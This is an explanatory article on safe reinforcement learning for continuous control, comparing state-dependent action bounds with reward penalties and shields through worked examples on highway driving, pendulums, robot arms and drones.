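# State-dependent action bounds in safe reinforcement learning for continuous control, compared with reward penalties and shields

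## The control problem and three ways to make it safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to robot arms, drones, cooling systems and cars, where the output is a continuous quantity such as a torque, a speed or a steering position. A bad action in such a system can break equipment or hurt people, and a program will try some bad actions as it learns. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent such actions, or at least make them rare.

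State-dependent action bounds are lower and upper limits on each component of the action. They are recomputed from the current state, and the controller cannot go outside them. The main alternatives, reward penalties and shields, don't restrict which actions the controller can choose. A reward penalty lowers the controller's reward when it does something unsafe. A shield is a separate component that checks each command and changes the unsafe ones before they reach the machine.

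### A car that chooses its own speed

A simple example of the control problem is a car that decides once a second how fast to drive. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen trained a fuller version in simulation, on a three-lane highway with a speed limit of 30 metres per second. Their program also chooses the car's position across the road, and ordinary motion controllers carry out both choices. The choice of speed is enough to introduce the terms.

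OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, defines the *state* as a complete description of the world at one moment. For the car, a workable state is its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. The *action* is the speed the car chooses next. The *reward* is a number received after each step. De Cooman and colleagues used a weighted sum of penalties, including one for driving well below the speed limit and one for following too closely. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, now usually a neural network trained by adjusting its weights. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic (random) policy gives a probability distribution over actions and draws one from it.

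Training aims at the *discounted return*, which adds up the rewards to come and gives later ones less weight:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *0. RL Basics*, a set of course notes hosted by Stanford University, gives the effective horizon as roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so rewards about 100 steps away still matter when γ = 0.99. The choice of γ affects safety because it determines how much a future crash counts. With one decision a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead keeps 74% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 4% at γ = 0.9.

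A *Markov decision process* consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The other vehicle's speed therefore belongs in the state, because the same gap could be to a lorry pulling away or to one standing still.

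### Learning when the actions are continuous

If the car could only choose between "slower", "same" and "faster", a learner could estimate the return from each choice and pick the one with the highest estimate. But speed can take any value in a range, so the learner cannot compare every option. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that finding the best action then means solving an optimisation problem at every step, which is too slow with a large neural network. Dividing the range into a grid becomes impractical as the number of action dimensions grows. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2187 possible actions, and with ten settings per joint it has ten million. A grid also discards the information that 20 and 21 metres per second are nearly the same action.

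Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training two networks together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, known as DDPG, learning goes as follows:

1. The car takes the actor's action plus some random noise, because a learner that never departs from its current habits finds nothing better.
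2. The program stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in a memory.
3. From a random batch of these records, the critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's action in s′. That is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what follows.
4. The actor's weights shift in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the critic's curve slopes upward at 22 metres per second, the actor's output in that state moves a little above 22.

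The fourth step relies on a slope, which will matter for every safety method that changes an action after the actor produces it. The noise in the first step also matters, because adding it to a safe action can make the action unsafe.

Three later algorithms appear throughout the experiments on safe control. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Its policy is random, with the network setting the centre of a bell curve and the program drawing the action from that curve. Each round collects new data with the current policy, then updates the policy using a clipped objective. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (20% in the best-scoring setting) away from its old value.

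*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced twin delayed DDPG (TD3). TD3 has a deterministic policy and adds noise to its actions only during training. Because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions, TD3 uses two and learns from the lower estimate. It updates the actor half as often as the critics.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which trains a random policy to maximise reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The entropy bonus keeps the policy exploring. Like TD3 and unlike PPO, SAC can learn from old data.

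### Safe actions, and states with none left

An action can be unsafe even if nothing bad happens immediately afterwards. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared at most, and has a stalled lorry 50 metres ahead. It needs 40 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for one more second, it still hasn't hit anything, but the gap has shrunk to 30 metres and no action can prevent a collision. Even with full braking, it hits the lorry two seconds later at 10 metres per second.

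The *safe action set* of a state therefore contains every action that keeps the system safe now and leaves at least one safe action at every later step. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that small changes of speed in the example take effect at once. At v metres per second, the car travels v metres in the next second and then needs v²/10 metres to stop, so v + v²/10 must not exceed the gap to the lorry. With a gap of 50 metres, the safe set is every speed up to about 17.9 metres per second. With a gap of 70 metres, the limit rises to about 21.9, so holding 20 is safe.

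The exact safe action set is usually unknown. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the part of it that a checking method can certify, called the *verified safe action set*. The paper writes the check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the method has verified the action and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. In the car example, a cautious checker might assume braking of only 4 metres per second squared. At 50 metres it then certifies speeds up to 16.4 metres per second and rejects those between 16.4 and 17.9, although they are safe. Guaranteeing safety usually means excluding some safe actions, and much of the technical work on bounds aims to exclude fewer of them.

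The guarantee follows by induction. If the system starts in a state with a verified safe action and takes it, every state that can follow is safe and also has a verified safe action, so the system can stay safe throughout the run. This requires that the system start in such a state and that the model behind φ cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do, although the model may be much simpler than the real system. For example, the certified speed of 16.4 metres per second is unsafe on ice if the brakes deliver only 2 metres per second squared, because the car would need about 67 metres to stop and would have 34. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. They also note that engineers often weaken the requirement to "legal" safety, which does not count accidents that other road users make inevitable.

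### Limits at every step and limits on average

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes limits on accumulated cost from limits that apply at every step. Accumulated costs are usually handled with a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the expected total over a run under a threshold. A *hard constraint* must hold at each step on its own. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 for every second of tailgating, and the threshold is an average of 1 per trip. Ninety-nine clean trips and one trip with 100 seconds of tailgating would meet that threshold, even though the last trip would violate a hard constraint against tailgating.

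A guarantee about average cost can easily be mistaken for one about every run, particularly when a theorem says "with high probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its guarantee unusually carefully. Its theorem gives a high probability that the *expected* cost of every selected policy stays under the limit, but does not bound the cost of each individual run. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive threshold is the wrong target when the aim is to have no violations. With a threshold of zero, the two kinds of limit are nearly equivalent, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. Learning a policy that meets this limit is still difficult. According to *SB-TRPO*, existing methods for average limits tend either to break the zero limit or to meet it with very poor performance on the task.

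*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of an aircraft's attitude limits, but notes that they need accurate models and make the controller cautious. It considers softer constraints adequate for exploration in simulation, for preferences, and for violations the system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit.

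Zhao and colleagues also distinguish methods by when the constraint holds: some are safe only once learning has converged, while others keep every intermediate policy safe. If a car trains in a simulator before going on the road, early crashes waste little more than computing time, but if it learns on the road, the crashes are real. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) requires constraints to hold at every state during learning as well as afterwards, and concedes that this may be intractable in general, because an action can have effects far in the future. It argues that in physical systems such as vehicles, robot arms and cooling plants, a correction over one or a few steps is often enough, even with inertia, provided that the limit leaves some slack. The lorry example shows why the slack matters, since no correction is enough if it comes one second too late.

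### Charging, overruling, capping

The simplest approach is to penalize tailgating in the reward. De Cooman and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever the following distance drops below a threshold. The car can still drive too close, but the critic's estimates for doing so fall, and the actor gradually moves away from it. The main attraction of this approach is that it needs no model of brakes or traffic, but the learner discovers the penalty only by incurring it. The penalty also has to be the right size. If full speed earns 1 point a second more than a sensible speed and tailgating loses only half a point, the car earns more reward by tailgating. Constrained Markov decision processes replace the fixed penalty with a limit on total unsafe behavior.

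A shield instead overrides unsafe actions. Suppose the policy proposes 25 metres per second when the lorry is 50 metres away, but only speeds up to 16.4 pass the shield's check. The shield then replaces the proposed speed with a randomly drawn safe speed or a backup controller's command (action replacement), or with 16.4, the nearest safe speed (action projection). If the check is sound, this gives a hard constraint from the first step of training. However, the shield requires a model and often extra computation at every step, and the learner receives the reward and next state from an action it did not propose. A shield can also be combined with a penalty. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* suggests softer reward shaping during training and a hard filter on actions at execution.

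The remaining option is to cap the speed the car can choose in the first place. The policy gives a normalised action between −1 and 1, and a rescaling function maps it to the range the current state allows. With the checker above, an output of 1 means 20 metres per second at a gap of 70 metres and 16.4 at a gap of 50. To guarantee anything, the cap needs the same kind of knowledge as a shield. With projection, the learner gets 16.4 whether it proposes 17, 25 or 30, whereas with a rescaled cap each output produces a different speed. Krasowski and colleagues call the general method action masking, and De Cooman and colleagues describe theirs as a preemptive kind of shielding. Each group presented its version as the first for continuous actions, so this form of the idea is fairly new.

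Most simulated control tasks already have *static* action bounds, which are the same in every state. An example is the maximum torque of a motor. Standard algorithms handle these bounds by squashing the last layer of the actor network. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) notes that Markov decision processes typically have a set of actions that does not depend on the state, and that fast implementations on graphics processors exploit this. But a static bound can guarantee safety only if it is right for the worst state that the system can reach. If a car could end up just behind a stalled lorry, the only static speed limit that guarantees safety is zero. A useful limit has to depend on the distance to the lorry, so it must be worked out for each state.

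## Computing the bounds from the state

How much an action bound guarantees depends on how it is derived. An engineer can write some bounds in a few lines, based on a rough idea of what a sensible controller would do. Others come from a calculation that covers every state the system might reach, and these hold as long as the model used in the calculation is valid.

### Rules of thumb

De Cooman and colleagues tried simple hand-written bounds on the inverted pendulum, a standard test task in which a motor at the pivot must swing a rod upright and balance it there. The action is a torque between −2 and 2. The angle θ is zero when the rod points straight up and positive when it leans left, and a positive torque pushes it left. The engineer already knows that, near the top, the rod should move slowly and a lean to one side needs a push towards the other. The bounds encode this knowledge, but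 the policy still has to learn how to swing the rod up.

The rules apply only when the rod is above the pivot and sin θ lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If the rod leans left and turns at no more than 0.3 radians per second, the lower limit stays at −2 and the upper limit becomes

a_upper = −(2 − ε) × sin θ / θ_T

Here θ_T = 0.3 marks the edge of the region, and ε = 0.1 keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point there. At sin θ = 0.15 the formula gives −1.9 × 0.5 = −0.95, so the permitted torque shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−2, −0.95]. The policy can choose how hard to push the rod back, but it can't apply zero torque or push the wrong way. The bounds are mirrored when the rod leans to the right.

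A faster rod gets close to full torque against its motion, with bounds of [−2, −1.9] if it is moving left and [1.9, 2] if it is moving right. If a rod leans right and rises towards the top slightly too fast, this crude rule pushes it back down until it is slow enough for the gentler rule to apply. De Cooman and colleagues do not prove that the rules keep the pendulum up, and present them only as an aid to stabilisation. They also wrote a second set of bounds to keep the pendulum away from its right-hand side, but had to make these bounds looser because stricter ones would have made the task unsolvable.

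Their bounds for a simulated lunar lander are similar. When the craft descends faster than a threshold, the lower limit on the main engine's command a rises from −1 to 0.01. The engine is off when a is 0 or less and runs at (1 + a)/2 of full power otherwise, so the rule forces at least 50.5% power. If the craft tilts too far, the bounds force a side engine on unless the craft is already rotating back fast enough. De Cooman and colleagues note that these bounds do not rule out crashes, though an engineer could tighten them.

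Bounds can also be based on even vaguer knowledge. In *CAMEL* (2025), a policy from a large language model suggests an action for each state, and the bounds are set a margin above and below it. Because the suggestion may be poor, the learner trains without the bounds part of the time. This method can make exploration more efficient, but it does not guarantee safety.

### A speed limit from the braking distance

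The highway bounds in De Cooman and colleagues' paper rest on physics. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b travels v²/2b before it stops. Suppose the vehicle ahead, at speed v_L, brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind, at speed v_F, does the same at the same moment. If the gap between them is Δx now, then once both have stopped it is

Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b

The braking criterion requires both this final gap and the present gap to exceed a minimum, Δx_safe. (The present gap matters when the vehicle ahead is the faster one, because then the gap only grows.) Setting the final gap equal to the minimum and solving for v_F gives the speed limit:

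v_u = √(v_L² + 2b(Δx − Δx_safe))

If the leader is travelling at 20 metres per second, braking is 5 metres per second squared, the gap is 40 metres and the safe gap is 10, the limit is √(400 + 300), or about 26.5 metres per second. At that speed the car needs 70 metres to stop and the leader needs 40, so the 40-metre gap shrinks to exactly 10. The car's limit falls as it closes in, and equals the leader's speed at a gap of 10 metres. At a gap of 60 metres the limit is 30 metres per second, the legal maximum on the simulated road, so beyond that distance the rule no longer restricts a car travelling within the legal limit. The program evaluates the formula for every visible vehicle ahead whose position across the road overlaps the car's, and uses the lowest result.

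The other action is the car's position across the road. For each possible position, the program applies the braking criterion to every visible vehicle that overlaps it, treating the car as the follower of vehicles ahead and the leader of vehicles behind. Suppose the car is in the middle lane at 25 metres per second, and a vehicle in the left lane is 20 metres behind, travelling at 30. If both braked, the final gap would be 20 + 62.5 − 90 = −7.5 metres, a collision, so the left lane is unsafe. A vehicle in the right lane is 40 metres ahead at 20 metres per second. The final gap would be 40 + 40 − 62.5 = 17.5 metres, so the right lane is safe. The bounds become the largest safe interval nearest to the car's present position. De Cooman and colleagues name the single interval as a limitation, because a car can pass an obstacle on either side, but one interval cannot include both sides and leave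 out the middle.

All of this assumes that drivers react instantly. If the car in the first example reacts one second late, it travels another 26.5 metres before it brakes, and it crashes instead of stopping with the planned 10-metre gap. Allowing for that second would lower the limit to about 21.9 metres per second. The criterion also assumes that both vehicles brake equally well. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 87.5 metres to stop but has only 80.

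Two further assumptions are easier to overlook. The program considers only vehicles in its state, so one hidden behind a lorry has no effect on the bounds. The limit also applies to the speed the policy requests, which a separate motion controller must then deliver. If another car cuts in and the limit drops from 30 to 22 metres per second, full braking at 5 metres per second squared still takes 1.6 seconds to reach the new limit. The bounded cars never crashed in De Cooman and colleagues' simulator, but any of these assumptions could fail on a real road.

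### Joint limits in robot arms

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used state-dependent bounds on robot arms in 2020, before De Cooman and colleagues presented their own bounds as the first of their kind.

The easiest case is a limit on how far a command can change in one step. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) computes each component's range from the previous action. If a command cannot exceed 1.0 or change by more than 0.2 per step, and the previous command was 0.9, the next must lie between 0.7 and 1.0. This interval is never empty, because repeating the previous command satisfies both limits.

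Bounds that enforce a joint's velocity limit are harder to compute, because the joint cannot stop accelerating instantly. Robot manufacturers limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, since high jerk shortens the life of the joints. In *TrueÆdapt*, Kiemel, Weitemeyer and colleagues (2020) trained a seven-joint arm to balance a ball on a plate while moving. Every 50 milliseconds, a neural network chose the next acceleration for each joint, and the program clipped it to the range allowed by the jerk, acceleration and velocity limits.

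Suppose a joint turns at 0.97 radians per second with no acceleration, its velocity limit is 1, and its jerk limit is 20 radians per second cubed. In one step of 0.05 seconds its acceleration can rise to 1. Looking a single step ahead, that seems fine, because the joint only reaches 0.995. But it is then still accelerating. Bringing the acceleration back to zero takes another step, and by the end of it the joint is turning at 1.02. Kiemel and colleagues avoid this by requiring the joint to reach its top velocity at exactly zero acceleration:

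v₀ + (a₀ + a₁)Δt/2 + a₁²/2J = v_max

The second term is the velocity gained in the next step, while the acceleration changes from a₀ to a₁. The third is the velocity gained afterwards, while the acceleration falls to zero at the jerk limit J. In the example, the highest permitted a₁ is about 0.70. The upper bound is the smallest of the values from the three limits. The calculation took at most 0.9 milliseconds for all seven joints, and no joint exceeded its limits in more than 100,000 simulated trajectories.

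Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, added limits on position. A joint must reach the end of its range with zero velocity, so the highest safe acceleration is the one from which the strongest possible deceleration still stops the joint exactly at the limit. The network decides only at fixed moments, but the ideal time to switch from one phase of braking to the next usually falls between them. Their method therefore solves the problem in stages, moving the switching times onto decision steps. Reflexxes, an existing motion library, assumes that acceleration can change at any time. At 300 decisions a second it produced almost the same motion as their method, but at 10 a second its trajectories broke both the position and the velocity limits.

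Kiemel and Kröger mapped a network output between −1 and 1 linearly onto the permitted range. De Cooman and colleagues later used the same mapping as the simplest of theirs. Computing the range took 111 microseconds per joint. In 1,000 trajectories at each of two decision rates, the joints reached but never exceeded their position and velocity limits.

These guarantees cover the commanded motion. *TrueÆdapt* computes its ranges from previous commands instead of sensor readings to avoid noise and delay. A separate controller then has to make the arm follow the commands. Kiemel and Kröger found that this controller smooths out rapid changes, so the arm's real accelerations match the commanded ones less closely at high decision rates.

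Joints can be treated one at a time because one joint's position limit does not depend on the others. Torques and collisions depend on several joints together, so Kiemel and Kröger's follow-up, *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021), keeps the bounds for the joint limits and adds a check at every decision that the robot has an alternative safe behaviour available. Neither random nor trained agents violated the constraints.

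### Sets the system never has to leave

The braking rule and the joint formulas both allow an action only if the system can still stop within its limits afterwards. Control theory generalises this principle with the *robust control invariant set*, a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever, despite any disturbance of limited size. A car behind a stalled lorry is safe at any moment when there is a gap between them, but the invariant set contains only the states in which the car can still stop in time.

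For example, a drone might have to stay within 1 metre of its hover height. In each step it can move up or down by at most 0.5 metres, and wind can move it by up to another 0.1 metres. Its next height is h + a + w, where h is its current height relative to the hover point, a is the chosen move and w is the movement caused by wind.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone flight, uses two operations that make such problems computable. For a linear model x′ = Ax + Bu + w, with actions u from a set U and disturbances w from a set W, they are

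Successors of I = AI ⊕ BU ⊕ W

Predecessors of T = A⁻¹((T ⊖ W) ⊕ (−BU))

The successors of a set I are all the states that can follow from it. The predecessors of a target set T are all the states from which some action leads into T, whatever the disturbance. The operation ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other, and ⊖ shrinks a set so that no disturbance can push the system from the smaller set out of the original.

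The toy drone's target range is −1 to 1 metres. Allowing for wind shrinks it to ±0.9, and 0.5 metres of control widens that to ±1.4. One move can therefore bring the drone back inside its limits from any height within ±1.4 metres. That includes the whole target range, so the target range is invariant. If gusts could reach 0.6 metres, the same calculation would give only ±0.9. A drone at the 1-metre limit could then descend by the full 0.5 metres and still be blown above the limit.

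Once the invariant set is available, the program can compute the bounds for a state by checking only one step ahead, because the set already accounts for later steps. At a height of 0.8 metres, a move a puts the drone somewhere between 0.7 + a and 0.9 + a. These heights are all within 1 metre if a is at most 0.1, so the bounds are [−0.5, 0.1].

Krasowski and colleagues applied this to a pendulum and to a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They describe the invariant set by its flat faces, as all states s with Cs ≤ q. They describe the states reachable in one step as a *zonotope*, which consists of a centre c plus a list of direction vectors (the columns of a matrix G), each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. The check is then

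Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where 1 is a column of ones. Each row concerns one face. The first term is how far the centre lies towards that face, and the second is how much further the zonotope extends in the same direction. For the toy drone and its upper limit, the row reads (0.8 + a) + 0.1 ≤ 1.

This formula tests one action. To use bounds, the learner needs a whole range, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that it cannot learn properly if the method verifies only one or a few actions. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, therefore search for the largest action set that passes. At every step, an optimiser looks for a set that meets these conditions:

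- it lies within the physical limits of the actuators;
- every state reachable at the next decision lies in the invariant set;
- the system stays within its state limits between decisions as well.

The set is a zonotope with fixed directions, and the optimiser adjusts its centre and its length along each direction. The exact volume takes a lot of computation, so the optimiser maximises the geometric mean of the lengths instead. The model is linear, and the disturbance includes the errors from linearising the real dynamics. This makes the problem convex, so a standard solver can find the global optimum.

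The induction argument for lasting safety relies on every state in the invariant set having at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The bounds contain only such actions, so the policy can choose any of them, however bad for the task, and still have a safe action at the next step. The argument fails if the bounds are empty in any later state, except the last state of a run of fixed length.

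### Intervals that come out too small, or empty

An invariant set ensures that a safe action exists, but the chosen type of interval may not be able to contain it. Krasowski and colleagues' first version of continuous action masking required a box with the same centre as the full action range. For the toy drone at 0.8 metres, the safe range is [−0.5, 0.1], but the largest safe interval centred on zero is [−0.1, 0.1], a third of that range. At 0.95 metres, the safe range is [−0.5, −0.05]. It doesn't contain zero, so no safe centred interval exists, although the drone could safely descend by anything from 5 to 50 centimetres.

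Letting both ends move freely solves this in one dimension, but not when several action components interact. In the quadrotor task of Stolz and colleagues, the two actions are separate thrusts. Their sum lifts the craft and their difference rotates it. If, for example, each thrust runs from 0 to 1 and the craft is safe only when the two differ by at most 0.05, the safe actions form a thin diagonal strip that covers 9.75% of the square. The largest upright box inside the strip measures 0.05 by 0.05, so it contains under 3% of the safe actions. Stolz and colleagues often found no solution for the quadrotor task when they used intervals. Their zonotopes can lie along the diagonal, and covered 28% of the action space on average.

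The strip in the example would be much closer to a box if one action controlled total thrust and another controlled rotation, as in Krasowski and colleagues' version of the quadrotor. They suggest finding suitable coordinates for the actions automatically by applying principal component analysis (a method for finding the main directions in data) to safe action sets from many states.

The highway bounds have a milder form of the problem. A car at 25 metres per second with a clear lane ahead can safely speed up to 30. It can also safely move into the right lane behind a vehicle 40 metres ahead that is travelling at 20. If it does both, it can no longer stop in time. The speed limit drops as soon as the car overlaps the new lane, but the car may already be going too fast by then.

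Obstacles cause a different loss, because the safe region around them isn't convex. In another of Stolz and colleagues' tasks, a point must travel around a circular obstacle. They draw a line tangent to the circle on the side facing the point, and exclude every action that would cross that line. This is safe, but it also excludes moves that would have passed well to one side of the obstacle.

If no action passes the check, the system needs a fallback. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing agent that hands over to adaptive cruise control when no safe lane change remains. De Cooman and colleagues' speed formula can also have no solution. If the leader is 5 metres ahead and moving at 20 metres per second, the formula gives 18.7 metres per second, which is slow enough for the gap to widen. If the leader is stationary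 at the same distance, the number under the square root is negative, so no speed satisfies the rule.

### The cost of the calculation and the quality of the model

Computing the sets takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle safe regions of any shape, but its computation grows exponentially, and Krasowski and colleagues put its practical limit at about four state variables. The computation for methods based on zonotopes and similar shapes usually grows only polynomially, but these methods restrict the shapes the sets can take. Krasowski and colleagues also report that converting an invariant set into a description by flat faces, which their check requires, takes too much computation in higher dimensions.

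Keeping everything as zonotopes avoids the conversion but makes the check harder. According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), deciding exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete, so computation time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. A faster test uses only linear constraints. Any zonotope that passes does fit, but the test can also reject one that fits, which makes the bounds tighter than necessary.

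Training took longer with action bounds in Stolz and colleagues' experiments, mostly because of the time needed to compute the action sets. For the point avoiding an obstacle, training took under 3 minutes without bounds and about 42 minutes with the fastest version of their method. For the planar quadrotor, the time rose from about 1 hour to 2.5 hours. They consider the extra time acceptable when the set provides a safety guarantee, but less clearly worthwhile when its only purpose is to speed up learning.

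A wrong model is a more serious problem than a slow one because the program gives no sign of the error. If gusts can really move the toy drone by 0.2 metres instead of 0.1, the approved move of 0.1 metres from a height of 0.8 can take it to 1.1. Assuming gusts of 0.4 metres avoids this, but it forces a drone at 0.8 metres to descend by at least 0.2, even in still air. Krasowski and colleagues recommend conformance checking, which tests whether a simplified model with its disturbances can reproduce all the recorded behaviour of the real system. The test cannot cover behaviour that nobody has recorded. The measured state must also be correct to within known error limits, so a guarantee for a car depends on its cameras and other sensors as well as its brakes.

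### Safe sets from data

Recent work tries to build the sets when no reliable model exists. For example, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) builds on a framework that collects all linear models consistent with noisy measurements into one set, then multiplies this set by the set of current states to find every possible next state.

Suppose the toy drone responds to a command a by moving ka, where k is unknown. A command of 0.4 metres produces a move of 0.42, and wind can change the move by at most 0.1 in either direction, so k lies between 0.8 and 1.3. At a height of 0.8 metres, the bounds must be safe for every k in this range, so the upper limit is 0.1/1.3, or about 0.077. A second test, in which a command of 0.5 produces a move of 0.47, rules out any k above 1.14 and raises the limit to about 0.088. More data can thus loosen the bounds without weakening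 the guarantee. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) describes a method that similarly updates its set of models while the system runs. The guarantee holds only if the limit on the noise is correct and the real system belongs to the family of models considered.

Neural networks can fit more complicated dynamics, but the guarantee then usually becomes probabilistic. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) predicts the next state with a learned model and uses the model's past errors to construct a region around the prediction that should contain the true state with probability at least 1 − δ. An action counts as safe only if its predicted safety margin is large enough to cover any error within that region. With δ = 0.01 and one decision a second, the true state could still fall outside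 the region about once every 100 seconds. Many of those misses would be harmless, but the method does not enforce a hard constraint. The proof also covers only the next state, so it doesn't guarantee that a safe action will be available afterwards.

Another option is to learn the safety certificate. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) trains a function that scores state-action pairs for safety, and compensates for learning error by tightening the limits on the state. If the error is at most ε, the extra margin is 2ε/(1 − β), where β is a constant below 1 in the certificate's definition. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the margin is 0.2, which would leave the toy drone 0.8 metres either side of its hover height. Raising β to 0.99 increases the margin to 2, which would leave no permitted height.

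*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) needs a model that can determine whether an action is feasible, but not an explicit description of the whole feasible set. It first trains a generator to produce feasible actions for each state, then trains the policy to choose among them. A perfect generator could produce every feasible action and no others, even where no box or zonotope could match the feasible set. A trained network only approximates this, so some of its actions may be unsafe without a further check.

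## Keeping the policy inside the bounds

A neural network can output any number, so a policy's actions can fall outside the computed limits. De Cooman and colleagues enforce the limits by confining the normalised action to the interval from −1 to 1, then rescaling it to the limits for the current state. The learning algorithm works only with the fixed interval, so the method fits existing actor-critic algorithms with few changes.

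### Confining the normalised action

The last layer of the actor network applies tanh, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. This keeps the actions of a policy without randomness in bounds, but the noise added during training can push an action outside them. If the network outputs 0.9 and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37% of the resulting actions exceed 1.

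De Cooman and colleagues therefore draw the action from a *truncated Gaussian*, which is a bell curve cut off at both limits and scaled up so that the rest has a total probability of 1. If f(x) is the height of the original curve and F(x) is the probability of a value below x, the new height between the limits l and u is

f(x) / (F(u) − F(l))

and zero elsewhere. In the example the denominator is about 0.63, so every remaining value becomes about 1.6 times as likely. The most likely action is still 0.9, but the average falls to 0.72 because the curve has lost much more on its upper side.

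With TD3, the finished controller uses the network's output directly. In SAC, the network sets both the centre and the width of the curve, and the finished controller takes the most likely action. SAC must also work out how a sampled action would shift if the network's weights changed. This is easy with an ordinary bell curve, because a sample equals the centre plus the width times a random number that does not depend on the network. De Cooman and colleagues state that this "reparametrization trick" does not work for a truncated curve, and they use a more general technique to get the derivative. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, instead use a standard sampling formula that is differentiable as it stands:

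x = F⁻¹(F(l) + y(F(u) − F(l)))

Here y is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a value.

The original version of SAC instead draws from a normal distribution and applies tanh to the sample itself. De Cooman and colleagues consider this equally workable, but chose truncation so that TD3 and SAC would handle the limits in the same way.

### Three rescaling functions

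The simplest rescaling function is linear. With ã for the normalised action and l and u for the current limits, the action is

a = l + (u − l)(ã + 1)/2

This works for any limits, but an output of 0 always maps to their midpoint, which moves as the limits change. That can be awkward if one action has a special role. Suppose zero torque keeps a balanced machine balanced. With limits of −2 and 5, an output of 0 produces a torque of 1.5, and the network has to output about −0.43 to produce zero torque.

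De Cooman and colleagues' other two functions fix an *anchor*, an action that a chosen output produces in every state. If an output of 0 always gives an action of 0, the piecewise linear function is

a = −l × ã for negative ã, and a = u × ã otherwise

and the hyperbolic function is

a = 2luã / ((l + u)ã − (u − l))

For limits of −2 and 5, the hyperbolic function simplifies to 20ã/(7 − 3ã). A policy output of ã = 0.5 gives 10/5.5, or about 1.82. The piecewise linear function gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the linear one gives −2 + 7 × 0.75 = 3.25.

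| Normalised action | Linear | Piecewise linear | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.18 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The piecewise linear function has a corner at the anchor, where its slope jumps from 2 to 5. The hyperbolic function is smooth, but its slope rises from 1.4 at the lower limit to 8.75 at the upper one, so a small change in the network's output moves the action about six times as far near the top of the range as near the bottom.

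An anchor must lie within the bounds in every state. An anchor of zero torque fails when the pendulum's bounds are [−2, −0.95], because the piecewise formula would turn an output of 0.5 into −0.475, which is above the upper bound. In De Cooman and colleagues' tests on the pendulum and the lunar lander, the linear and piecewise linear functions performed best, and the highway experiments used only those two. The code for the smaller tests, published as *State-dependent action bounds*, also offers plain clipping.

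### The same decision problem with fewer actions

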